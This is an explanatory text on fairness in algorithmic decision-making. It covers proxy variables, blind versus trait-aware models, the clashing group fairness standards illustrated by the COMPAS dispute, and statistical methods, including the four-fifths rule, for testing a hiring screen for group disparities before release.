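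That tool worked from a list of terms, but the language models employers can use today take in the whole text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) points out that these models can readily infer an author's age, location and gender from it. Removing the clues to these traits could distort the text, and a programmer would first have to find them all.

Better measurements come from Facebook's advertising system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people and find other users who resembled them. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed to provide a different version for housing, credit and job advertisements. Called Special Ad Audiences, it ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields.

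Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters to Facebook's ordinary and blind tools and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the blind one. The researchers also uploaded a list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer might to find similar recruits, and the blind tool produced an audience largely of men aged 25 to 34. They did not think Facebook had built the tool incorrectly. It had removed the fields it promised to remove, but users' online behaviour still revealed much of the same information.

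### Why not delete the proxies too?

In most large datasets, many inputs are each slightly more common in one group, and together they reveal who belongs to it. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history can combine many weak signals like this into strong evidence of a person's sex. Deleting a proxy, such as a club listed on a form, would work only if it were the only one.

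Suppose a company records many yes-or-no facts about people. Each is true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and within each group the facts are unrelated to one another. A guess at someone's group based on one fact is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 25 facts is right about 85% of the time, and one based on the majority of 101 facts is right about 98% of the time. If a programmer deletes ten of the 101, guesses based on the rest are still right about 97% of the time.

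In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well the other inputs reveal a protected trait in real data. They used the chance that a model, given one person from each group, correctly tells which is which, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For sex, the result was 0.93 in a well-known set of American income records and 0.998 in chest X-rays. For race in a set of COMPAS records, it was only 0.69.

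The researchers then corrupted the training labels to see how much of this bias a model would pick up without being given the trait. In the income records, they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. The resulting model's false negative rate was 21 percentage points higher for women than for men, up from 8 points with the original labels. The same change to the labels of Black defendants in the COMPAS data raised the gap only from 17 to 21 points, which could be chance. This makes sense, because a model without the trait can reproduce a prejudice against a group only as far as its other inputs indicate who belongs to it.

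When Ceccon and colleagues removed proxies one by one, starting with the strongest, the bad labels did less harm. So removing proxies can work if the programmer removes enough of them, but the same inputs may also contain information that the system needs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who note that relevant criteria may "happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". Kleinberg and colleagues ask how a mortgage lender could judge risk at all without knowing an applicant's income, assets or repayment history.

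One way to tell a proxy from a relevant input is to use the US Federal Reserve's definition, under which an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with a group (Sharma, 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*). Membership in the club is a proxy because members and non-members of the same group had the same chance of getting the job. Income is not a proxy as long as people with higher incomes are also more likely to repay within each group.

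Many inputs contain both useful information and clues to a protected trait. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, gives the example of the length of a credit history, which helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could treat all histories above a certain length as equal, which would keep some of the useful information and make older applicants harder to identify.

Programmers can also miss a proxy if they check only its overall correlation with the group. In one of Sharma's simulations, the correlation between an input and a group was just 0.02, but the group made up about 78% of the records in one narrow range of that input, compared with 20% of all records.

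### The case for blindness

Many people believe that two applicants who are alike in every relevant way should get the same decision, whatever their race or sex. A model that does not use those traits gives them the same score. If a model uses them and scores the two differently, the applicant with the lower score could fairly complain that she was judged by what other members of her group had done. At St George's, a rule against using race or sex would have prohibited the penalties Franglen wrote into his program.

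The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* call blindness to race or sex the easiest check to do, since it only requires looking at the list of inputs, but "the hardest to defend". If companies could use race for good purposes, someone would have to judge what each company was really using it for. Some companies would get it wrong, and a few might use the permission as cover for old prejudices.

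Using the trait may also be illegal. American law can treat using race in a decision as disparate treatment, even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and colleagues, who favour letting models use race in some cases, admitted in 2019 that courts would be very uncomfortable with this. The US Supreme Court has since banned race-conscious college admissions, as Okafor notes in *The Myth of Colorblind Fairness*.

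Ferrara objects that blindness does not achieve its aim of equal treatment. On this view, equal treatment requires that a model's reasoning not depend on group membership even indirectly, so a model that uses proxies fails. A defender of blindness could reply that almost every useful input is related to some group, and that a bank that refuses a woman because of her low income has not refused her because of her sex. This is a good answer for income but not for the club, because the company could learn nothing from club membership except which group an applicant probably belonged to.

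### The case for letting the model see the trait

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argued that a model given a trait such as race can be more accurate and more equal than a model without it. In a later example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a company predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating. The ratings still help predict sales across the whole staff, so a model that isn't given sex relies on them and underestimates the women. A model that is given each person's sex can use the ratings for men and ignore them for women.

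Kleinberg and colleagues used survey data about 4,274 white and 469 Black Americans who had attended four-year colleges to test the effect of leaving out race. They trained models to predict college grades from school results, then simulated admissions in which 14% of those admitted would go on to have a grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of those admitted when the model left out race, 11% when the researchers adjusted the school results so that Black and white students had the same averages, and 19% when the model included race.

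School results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, so a model that didn't use race put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth when the model that used race put them in the safest tenth. A college using the race-blind model would reject some strong Black applicants and admit weaker Black applicants instead.

The simulated college also ranked Black and white applicants on separate lists and chose how many to admit from each. Race therefore affected admissions even when the model was not given it, so the 7% is not what a fully colour-blind college would get. The sample of Black students was also small, and American colleges can no longer use separate lists.

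The argument also depends on a trustworthy label. In the sales example, an input, the ratings, was biased, but the label was actual sales. The label itself was biased in the club example, so a model given each applicant's group would score group A at 50% and group B at 30%, restoring the managers' full 20-point gap.

Even when the label is accurate, a model given race or sex may make less equal decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a company that wants managers who will stay at least five years, and where women are more likely to leave early. A model with access to each applicant's sex could make better predictions by favouring men, which they consider unlawful discrimination. Programmers therefore need to know where the bias comes from before they can tell whether giving the model the trait will help.

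### Deciding and testing

To find out where the bias comes from, programmers need to know which group each person belongs to. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could not have found the bias in the hospital software without knowing patients' race. Programmers can keep this information out of the model's inputs and use it only to compare results, so that no applicant's score depends on it.

In the club example, the company could use its records of each applicant's group to find the 7-point gap in scores. It could then compare members with non-members inside each group and see that membership made no difference to who got hired. A company that deletes the group from all its records can make neither check, and its model will be no fairer. Where nobody has recorded the trait, testers can sometimes estimate it. European law also allows some use of sensitive data to check for bias.

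Some methods use group data in a way that falls between deciding and testing. Sharma proposes a program that learns from group data how to alter a proxy so that it reveals less about the group. The final model receives the altered input but not the group itself. In Californian census data, low education was a proxy for one racial category. Leaving education out made a model slightly worse at predicting income, and using altered versions instead avoided about half to nine tenths of that loss. But the method deals with one input at a time, so a model could still infer the group from a combination of other inputs.

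Meta, Facebook's parent company, also no longer relies on leaving out race and sex. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The department explains that Meta's new system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who see it, by sex and estimated race, and tries to reduce the difference. Someone who believes a system should never use race could object that changing who sees an advertisement on this basis is itself a decision based on race. That objection does not apply to a test that only compares results and does not change anyone's score.

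## Which definition of fairness should a system meet?

Meta designed its new system so that the people who see an advertisement resemble the people eligible to see it. A lender might instead want to make mistakes at the same low rate for men and women, and a court might want a risk score of 7 to mean the same for every defendant. Researchers have expressed each aim as a formula. When the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in another, a system can rarely satisfy all of them.

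### Standards for groups

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the system selects a person, *Y* = 1 means the person is qualified, and *g* is the person's group. For example, P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, *g*) is the chance that a qualified member of group *g* is selected. A system meets a standard if its quantity is the same for every group. The last three columns apply the standards to the invented hiring screen, where 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B were qualified.

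| Standard | Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *g*) | 50% | 30% | No |
| Equal false positive rates | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, *g*) | 20% | 8.6% | No |
| Equal false negative rates | P(*D* = 0 ∣ *Y* = 1, *g*) | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Equal precision | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, *g*) | 80% | 80% | Yes |

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, is the only one of these definitions that a tester can check without knowing who was qualified. The four-fifths rule used in American employment law is a looser version. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a company could meet it by choosing qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B, as long as the percentages matched. This could happen by accident if the company had little data about group B.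 Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction, since a flawless screen would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. Ferrara adds that a model can favour a group because of one input and penalise it because of another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals.

Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalised odds, which requires a system to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each group. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the people who merit the favourable decision. For a bank, this means people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A system that made no errors would meet both definitions. The hiring screen provides equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because it selects unqualified people from group A more than twice as often.

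Equal precision matters most to whoever acts on the result, since an employer wants the candidates invited to interview to be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. For scores, the matching standard is calibration, which requires P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, *g*) to be the same for each group at every score *s*. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision when a cut-off is applied. Suppose everyone above the cut-off has either a 60% or a 90% chance of being qualified. Precision is then 75% for a group in which half of those selected have the 90% chance, but 67.5% for a group in which only a quarter do.

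### Standards for individuals

A system can satisfy any of these averages and still treat two similar people very differently. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should get similar treatment. For a yes-or-no decision about two people *x* and *x′*, this means:

|P(*D* = 1 ∣ *x*) − P(*D* = 1 ∣ *x′*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the task. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. Hardt and colleagues note that the difficulty is finding a suitable measure. An employer who treats a career break as a large difference and one who ignores it could both say they treat similar people alike.

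Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. As *Fairness and Machine Fairness* explains it, a decision is fair only if the person would have got the same one had they belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(*D*<sub>A</sub> = 1 ∣ *x*, *g*) = P(*D*<sub>B</sub> = 1 ∣ *x*, *g*)

where *D*<sub>A</sub> is the decision this person would have received as a member of group A, and *D*<sub>B</sub> as a member of group B. This asks for more than changing the name on a CV. A woman who took three years off to raise children might, as a man, have had no gap in her career, so a model that penalises gaps could fail even if it never learns anyone's sex. The standard therefore excludes any input that group membership affects, which may include most of the useful ones. Nobody can observe the other life, either, so testers have to assume a theory of what causes what, and reasonable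 people may assume different ones.

The hiring table contains only totals, so it cannot show whether the screen meets either individual standard.

### Why the group standards conflict

The hiring screen fails on false positives even though its precision and false negative rate are the same for both groups. It could not do otherwise. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* are qualified. The screen selects all of these except the ones it misses:

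qualified people selected = *pN* × (1 − false negative rate)

At a precision of 80%, there is one unqualified person for every four qualified people selected. In general, there are (1 − precision) / precision unqualified people for each qualified one, so:

unqualified people selected = *pN* × (1 − false negative rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

The group has (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people altogether. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

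false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

This identity comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. With the hiring screen's numbers, it gives:

Group A: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 20%

Group B: (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 8.6%

The last two factors are the same in both lines, so the whole difference comes from the first. Because that factor depends only on the base rate, retraining cannot remove the difference while the other two stay equal.

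The company can choose what to give up. If it wants equal false positive rates of 8.6% and a precision of 80%, it must turn away about 329 of the 500 qualified people in group A, instead of 100. It can instead keep the false negative rate at 20% and match the false positive rates by interviewing 80 more unqualified people from group B, but precision for that group then falls to 63%. Equal selection rates of 50% would mean interviewing 500 people from group B, of whom at most 300 could be qualified.

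A screen that never selected an unqualified person could have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups. In each group, its precision would be 100%, it would have no false positives, and it could still miss 20% of the qualified people. But 17% of those rejected from group A would be qualified, compared with 8% from group B, so rejection would mean different things in the two groups. Only perfect prediction removes that difference too, and even then the screen would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

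Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome do too.

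The main idea of the proof fits in a few lines. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of those without it. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to:

*x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If qualified people have an average score of 0.8 in both groups, unqualified people must average 0.2 in group A and 0.086 in group B. The averages for unqualified people are equal across the groups only when qualified people average 1 and unqualified people average 0.

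Chouldechova's identity describes what happens at one cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's result about scores involves no cut-off, so choosing a better one does not avoid it. They also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their proof applies equally to a human who estimates risks.

### The COMPAS dispute

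These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk".

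| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

A Black defendant who stayed out of trouble was almost twice as likely to have a higher-risk score as a white defendant who did the same. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was racially neutral because its predictions were right about equally often for both groups (63% and 59%). In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the later name equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias.

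Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored base rates and inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited the company's own user guide, which stated that medium scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio of false positive rates rose from about 2:1 to 3:1.

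Both sides had their arithmetic right, as the identity shows:

Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45%

White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23%

The first factor is higher for Black defendants because their recorded base rate is higher. The last is higher because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. The identity doesn't require a gap of this size, or even in this direction. But Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate at equal precision would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

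By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers had independently concluded that no score could satisfy both sides, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. They did not agree on which side should give way. Nathan Srebro, who had worked on equalised odds, thought equal precision leaves one group "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the score.

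Chouldechova changed how COMPAS scores were read so that errors were equally common among Black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, about 380 fewer of them in ProPublica's data would have been wrongly rated higher risk, but about 375 more who went on to reoffend would have been rated low risk. The change also requires a different cut-off for Black defendants, which means treating people differently by race.

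Other researchers questioned ProPublica's data and the rest of its analysis. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had made an important error in building their two-year data, which left too many reoffenders in it. This error inflates the base rates and the precision. It should matter much less for the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate, which is calculated only from people who did.

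ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to work out part of the secret formula from public data. After accounting for how the score varies with age, the researchers found that it did not necessarily depend on race. They also suspected that many scores were wrong, which neither side's preferred measure would reveal to a defendant. Hamilton (2019), a lawyer and criminologist, treats the choice of error measure as one of the parties' strategies for arguing their case.

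### How to choose

It is sensible to start by asking who each kind of mistake harms. When a high score means jail, a false positive harms someone who would have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova calculates that if everyone rated higher risk served a year and everyone else went free, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average 0.449 − 0.235 = 0.214 years, or about 78 days, longer than white defendants who did not reoffend. In hiring, or in choosing patients for extra care, the person harmed is usually someone the system wrongly passes over, so equal false negative rates matter more. A high risk score may also benefit someone, as when American federal probation officers use it to decide who gets help as well as supervision.

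Mistakes also harm other people. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Someone who accepts the higher figure will care a good deal about false negatives, and about which neighbourhoods suffer the crimes that follow.

A practical argument for equal precision and calibration is that they let users read a score the same way for every group. In Broward County, the same COMPAS score meant a lower risk for women than for men, so a judge who knew this had good reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's sex. That makes the score hard to defend as a neutral measure.

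All of these comparisons depend on the label, and in criminal justice the label is an arrest or a charge, not a crime. American police solved only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of reported property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. Measured against arrests, a score that flagged exactly the people who reoffended would have a precision of 80% for the first group and 60% for the second, and false positive rates of 17% and 29%. A tester who relied on these figures would wrongly conclude that the score was biased against the second group, whose reoffenders are caught less often.

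The selection rates (50% each) and the false negative rates (0% each) would both give the right impression. But false negative rates can also mislead if the reoffenders whom police catch differ from those they miss. Selection rates do not depend on the label, so when the label is unreliable, a gap between them may be the most informative number available, despite its faults. A better label, if one exists, is more useful still. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violence instead of minor drug offences, because researchers think arrest records for violence are less distorted by where police look.

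Base rates may differ because of past injustice even when they are measured accurately. Suppose group B in the hiring example has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools. A screen with equal error rates would pass that disadvantage on, while equal selection rates would offset it. Whether to offset it depends partly on how selection affects the people selected. A place on a training course could help an applicant catch up, but a loan that someone cannot repay leaves them with fees and a damaged credit record, so equal lending rates could make a poor group poorer. Error rates also cannot settle whether the employer shares responsibility for the disadvantage. Some people would say it is not responsible for what the schools did, and others that it shares in the wrong if it gains from its applicants' unequal schooling.

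### Can equal rates hurt the people they are meant to help?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think most of these standards are the wrong target. In their view, a programmer should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and then apply one cut-off to everybody. Such a system will usually have unequal error rates, but it holds each individual to the same rule.

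To see why, suppose every defendant has either a 10% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and a court jails those at 60%. One group of 1,000 has 400 people at 60%, and another group of 1,000 has 200, so their false positive rates are 23% and 10%. To lower the first group's rate to 10%, the court would have to release 225 people with a 60% risk, of whom 135 would reoffend. To raise the second group's rate to 23% instead, it would have to jail about 114 people with only a 10% risk.

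They ran a similar calculation on the Broward County data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violence. If society is willing to jail four people to prevent one violent crime, the right cut-off is a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is then to set the cut-off at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The printed text has these two figures the other way round, but the reasoning only works in this order.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% go to jail although the court considers their risk acceptable. Black defendants between 25% and 31% go free, and because victims of violence mostly know their attackers, the harm falls largely on Black communities.

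A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. If police in Broward County arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and COMPAS correctly rated all of them low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29% without anyone being better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that they could equalise the rates by throwing away information about Black defendants until those defendants' scores were barely better than random.

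Calibration is not a sufficient test of fairness. If Black and white borrowers in the same postcode default equally often, a bank could ignore applicants' incomes and score them by postcode alone. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated, even if it refused nearly all the Black applicants who live in riskier areas.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a later version of the paper. Their main example is a college that values both academic preparation and diversity in its students. They prove that meeting any of several popular definitions of fairness would usually leave the college with less of both than if it had aimed for them directly. One prominent definition would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. They conclude that programmers should treat an algorithm as a policy and compare its consequences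 with those of the alternatives.

Hardt and colleagues have an answer for at least some of these cases. If a bank knows little about borrowers in group B, it will struggle to tell those who will repay from those who won't, and under a single cut-off the good borrowers lose out. If the bank must give good borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan, it loses more money from its own poor predictions, so it has a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in error rates often has nothing to do with worse information. In Broward County, their model of violent reoffending ranked risk about as accurately among Black defendants as among white defendants, but the false positive rates differed widely.

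That reply is convincing for Broward County, but the bank that scores by postcode is the kind of case Hardt and colleagues have in mind. Comparing false negative rates would show that the bank was turning away good Black borrowers far more often than good white ones, which a calibration test would not reveal.

The case for a single cut-off also depends on the risk estimates being sound and on mistakes doing the same harm whoever they affect. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that either condition can fail. If jailing a Black defendant does more damage to families and neighbourhoods than jailing a white one, for example, different cut-offs might be justified. Their criticism is therefore strongest against forcing two rates to match without asking why they differ. It is a much weaker reason to stop measuring the rates, since a gap may be the only visible sign of a bad label or missing data.

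### Choosing without noticing

A programmer who never considers these standards still ends up with one of them. If they train a model for accuracy and apply one cut-off to everyone, the scores will typically be close to calibrated, and the error rates will differ between groups wherever the base rates do. Northpointe defended roughly this result, and said it had designed COMPAS to be equally accurate for each group. Many teams will reach the same result without intending to, by accepting their software's default settings.

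Choosing which errors to equalise requires a judgement about whose losses count for more. A better model can reduce those losses, but it cannot settle the choice. Idaho legislators tried to make the choice openly in 2019 with a bill that would have required equal error rates from scores used before trial, but it did not pass. Broward County officials told ProPublica that neither its findings nor later research had changed how they used the scores.

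## How do you measure differences between groups before release?

A programmer who wants to choose a fairness standard, instead of inheriting one from default settings, should choose it before seeing any results. Testing the system is then mostly counting. It is harder to find suitable data, allow for chance and work out why a gap exists. A workable procedure has eight steps:

1. Write down what the system decides and who loses when it is wrong.
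2. Choose which rates to compare and what result counts as a failure.
3. Assemble test cases that resemble the people the system will judge, and keep them out of training.
4. Calculate the rates for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women.
5. Work out how much of each gap chance could explain.
6. Look for the cause of each gap that remains.
7. Record the data, the results and everything you tried.
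8. Decide whether to release the system, change it or abandon it.

### Testing the hiring screen

The invented hiring screen selects 50% of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 30% of the 1,000 from group B. The worst error is rejecting someone who could do the job, so suppose the company decides not to release the screen if the two groups' false negative rates differ by more than five percentage points. The company also compares selection rates and will investigate if the impact ratio is below 0.8, the four-fifths mark from American employment practice.

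The test cases should be recent applicants. Current employees would be more convenient, because the company knows how well they work, but earlier selectors approved all of them, and the company will also use the screen on people like those the selectors rejected. If few applicants come from one group, the company can collect extra cases from it, since the precision of a group's rate depends on how many of its members are in the test, not on their share of the total.

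The screen has a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, which is within the limit. But its impact ratio is 0.6, so the company has to investigate.

### Could the gap be chance?

A common check divides the gap in selection rates by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two selection rates, *p* is the combined rate, and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants. If the screen had no tendency to favour either group, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, and many testers use ±2 as their threshold. In the next table, the selection rates stay at 50% and 30% and only the number of people changes.

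| Applicants per group | Selected, A and B | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 and 300 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 50 and 30 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 10 and 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.27 to 1.34 |

With 1,000 people per group, chance is not a believable explanation for the gap. With 100 per group, there is good evidence of a gap, but the true ratio could still be above 0.8. With 20 per group, you can't distinguish bias from chance, because if 16 of the 40 applicants were chosen for interviews by lottery, the two groups would differ by at least four interviews about a third of the time.

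The result for 20 people is compatible both with a screen that selects group B at a quarter of group A's rate and with one that favours group B, but it is easy to misread as a pass. A programmer can avoid this mistake by calculating the necessary sample size before the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 30%, a test needs about 93 people per group. For a gap between 50% and 40%, it needs about 390 per group.

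Ferrara builds this idea into a testing method. It uses standard significance tests for large groups and, for small ones, Bayesian inference, which estimates how plausible each size of gap is. It also gives the smallest gap detectable in the data for each group. Anything smaller falls in a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to determine whether a gap exists.

In very large samples, by contrast, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If a system selects 50.0% of a million people from one group and 49.8% of a million from another, z is 2.8, though few people would call the gap important. American courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, according to Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

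### Looking for the cause

Totals can hide the reason for a real gap. Suppose the company is filling sales and engineering jobs, and the screen selects 60% of sales applicants and 20% of engineering applicants in every group.

| | Group A applied | Group A selected | Group B applied | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 750 | 450 | 250 | 150 |
| Engineering | 250 | 50 | 750 | 150 |
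| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

The overall impact ratio is 0.6, but it is 1 within each job, so changing the screen would be the wrong remedy. The company might still want to know why so few people from group B apply for sales, especially if it chose who saw the advertisements.

If the gap appears within both jobs, the next thing to check is the company's record of who was qualified, because the selection rates of 50% and 30% exactly match the shares of each group recorded as qualified. The false negative rates also depend on that record.

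The company could ask experienced staff to reassess a random sample of the rejected applicants it had labelled unqualified, without showing them each applicant's group or the original verdict. Group B has 640 such applicants. If 100 of them could do the job, as in the earlier example, a sample of 64 should include about ten of them. Scaling that up gives group B a false negative rate of about 40%, or about 33% on a cautious estimate that allows for the small sample. If a similar check of group A finds no such mistakes, its rate stays near 20%. The gap is then far over the five-point limit, and the company should not release the screen.

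Programmers can also check the model itself by removing one input at a time to see which one produces the gap, or by running paired tests. Ferrara describes a test for a ranking whose formula is secret. It removes the part of both the ranking and group membership that legitimate inputs explain, then checks whether the remaining parts are still related. This can separate a gap due to, say, education from one due to group membership itself. But someone has to decide which inputs are legitimate. If managers give women unfairly low ratings and the tester accepts ratings as legitimate, the test will treat the resulting gap as legitimate too.

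Another of Ferrara's methods uses a second model to predict a person's group solely from how much each input raised or lowered their score. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently in some way. This can expose biases that cancel out in the totals. However, the method would also flag a lender's model that relied on income if incomes differed between groups, so a positive result shows where to look but does not prove discrimination.

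### The four-fifths rule

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 0.8 threshold to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the number, but a later account of the drafting describes two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test but settled for a simpler rule because they doubted that the state's enforcement staff could run one. They then chose 80% as the midpoint between the 70% that some of them wanted and the 90% that others wanted.

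Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths threshold in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to identify the serious ones. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small.

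Raghavan and Kim explain that American courts have generally refused to treat this rule of thumb as decisive. A ratio below 0.8 does not always establish even a preliminary case of discrimination, and employers are not protected by a higher one. They add that the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a guide to automated hiring tools, repeated that the rule is no substitute for a significance test. Many programmers have nevertheless mistaken the rule for the legal definition of discrimination.

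The ratio also has faults as a measurement. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown bias against men. (Even at the larger firm z is only about 1.6, so chance remains a fair explanation.)

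The next comparison is between a highly selective employer and one that hires most applicants. The first hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The second hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81, which passes. Yet the gap amounts to five jobs per 1,000 Black applicants at the first employer and 170 at the second. If the second employer reported rejections instead, the gap would look much larger, because it rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones.

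When a system gives scores, the ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that group B's are half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that accepts 93% of group A gives an impact ratio of 0.90. One that accepts 50% gives 0.62, and one that accepts 7% gives 0.34. A company could pass by choosing a low cut-off, then interview people in order of score, which would put group B at a disadvantage again. A tester should therefore calculate the ratio at the cut-off the company will use, and compare the whole range of scores if staff will see the ranking.

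The ratio can also fall when an employer's efforts get group B more interviews. If a recruitment drive brings in 500 more applicants from group B and the screen selects 50 of them, the group gets 350 interviews instead of 300, but its selection rate drops to 23% and the impact ratio to 0.47.

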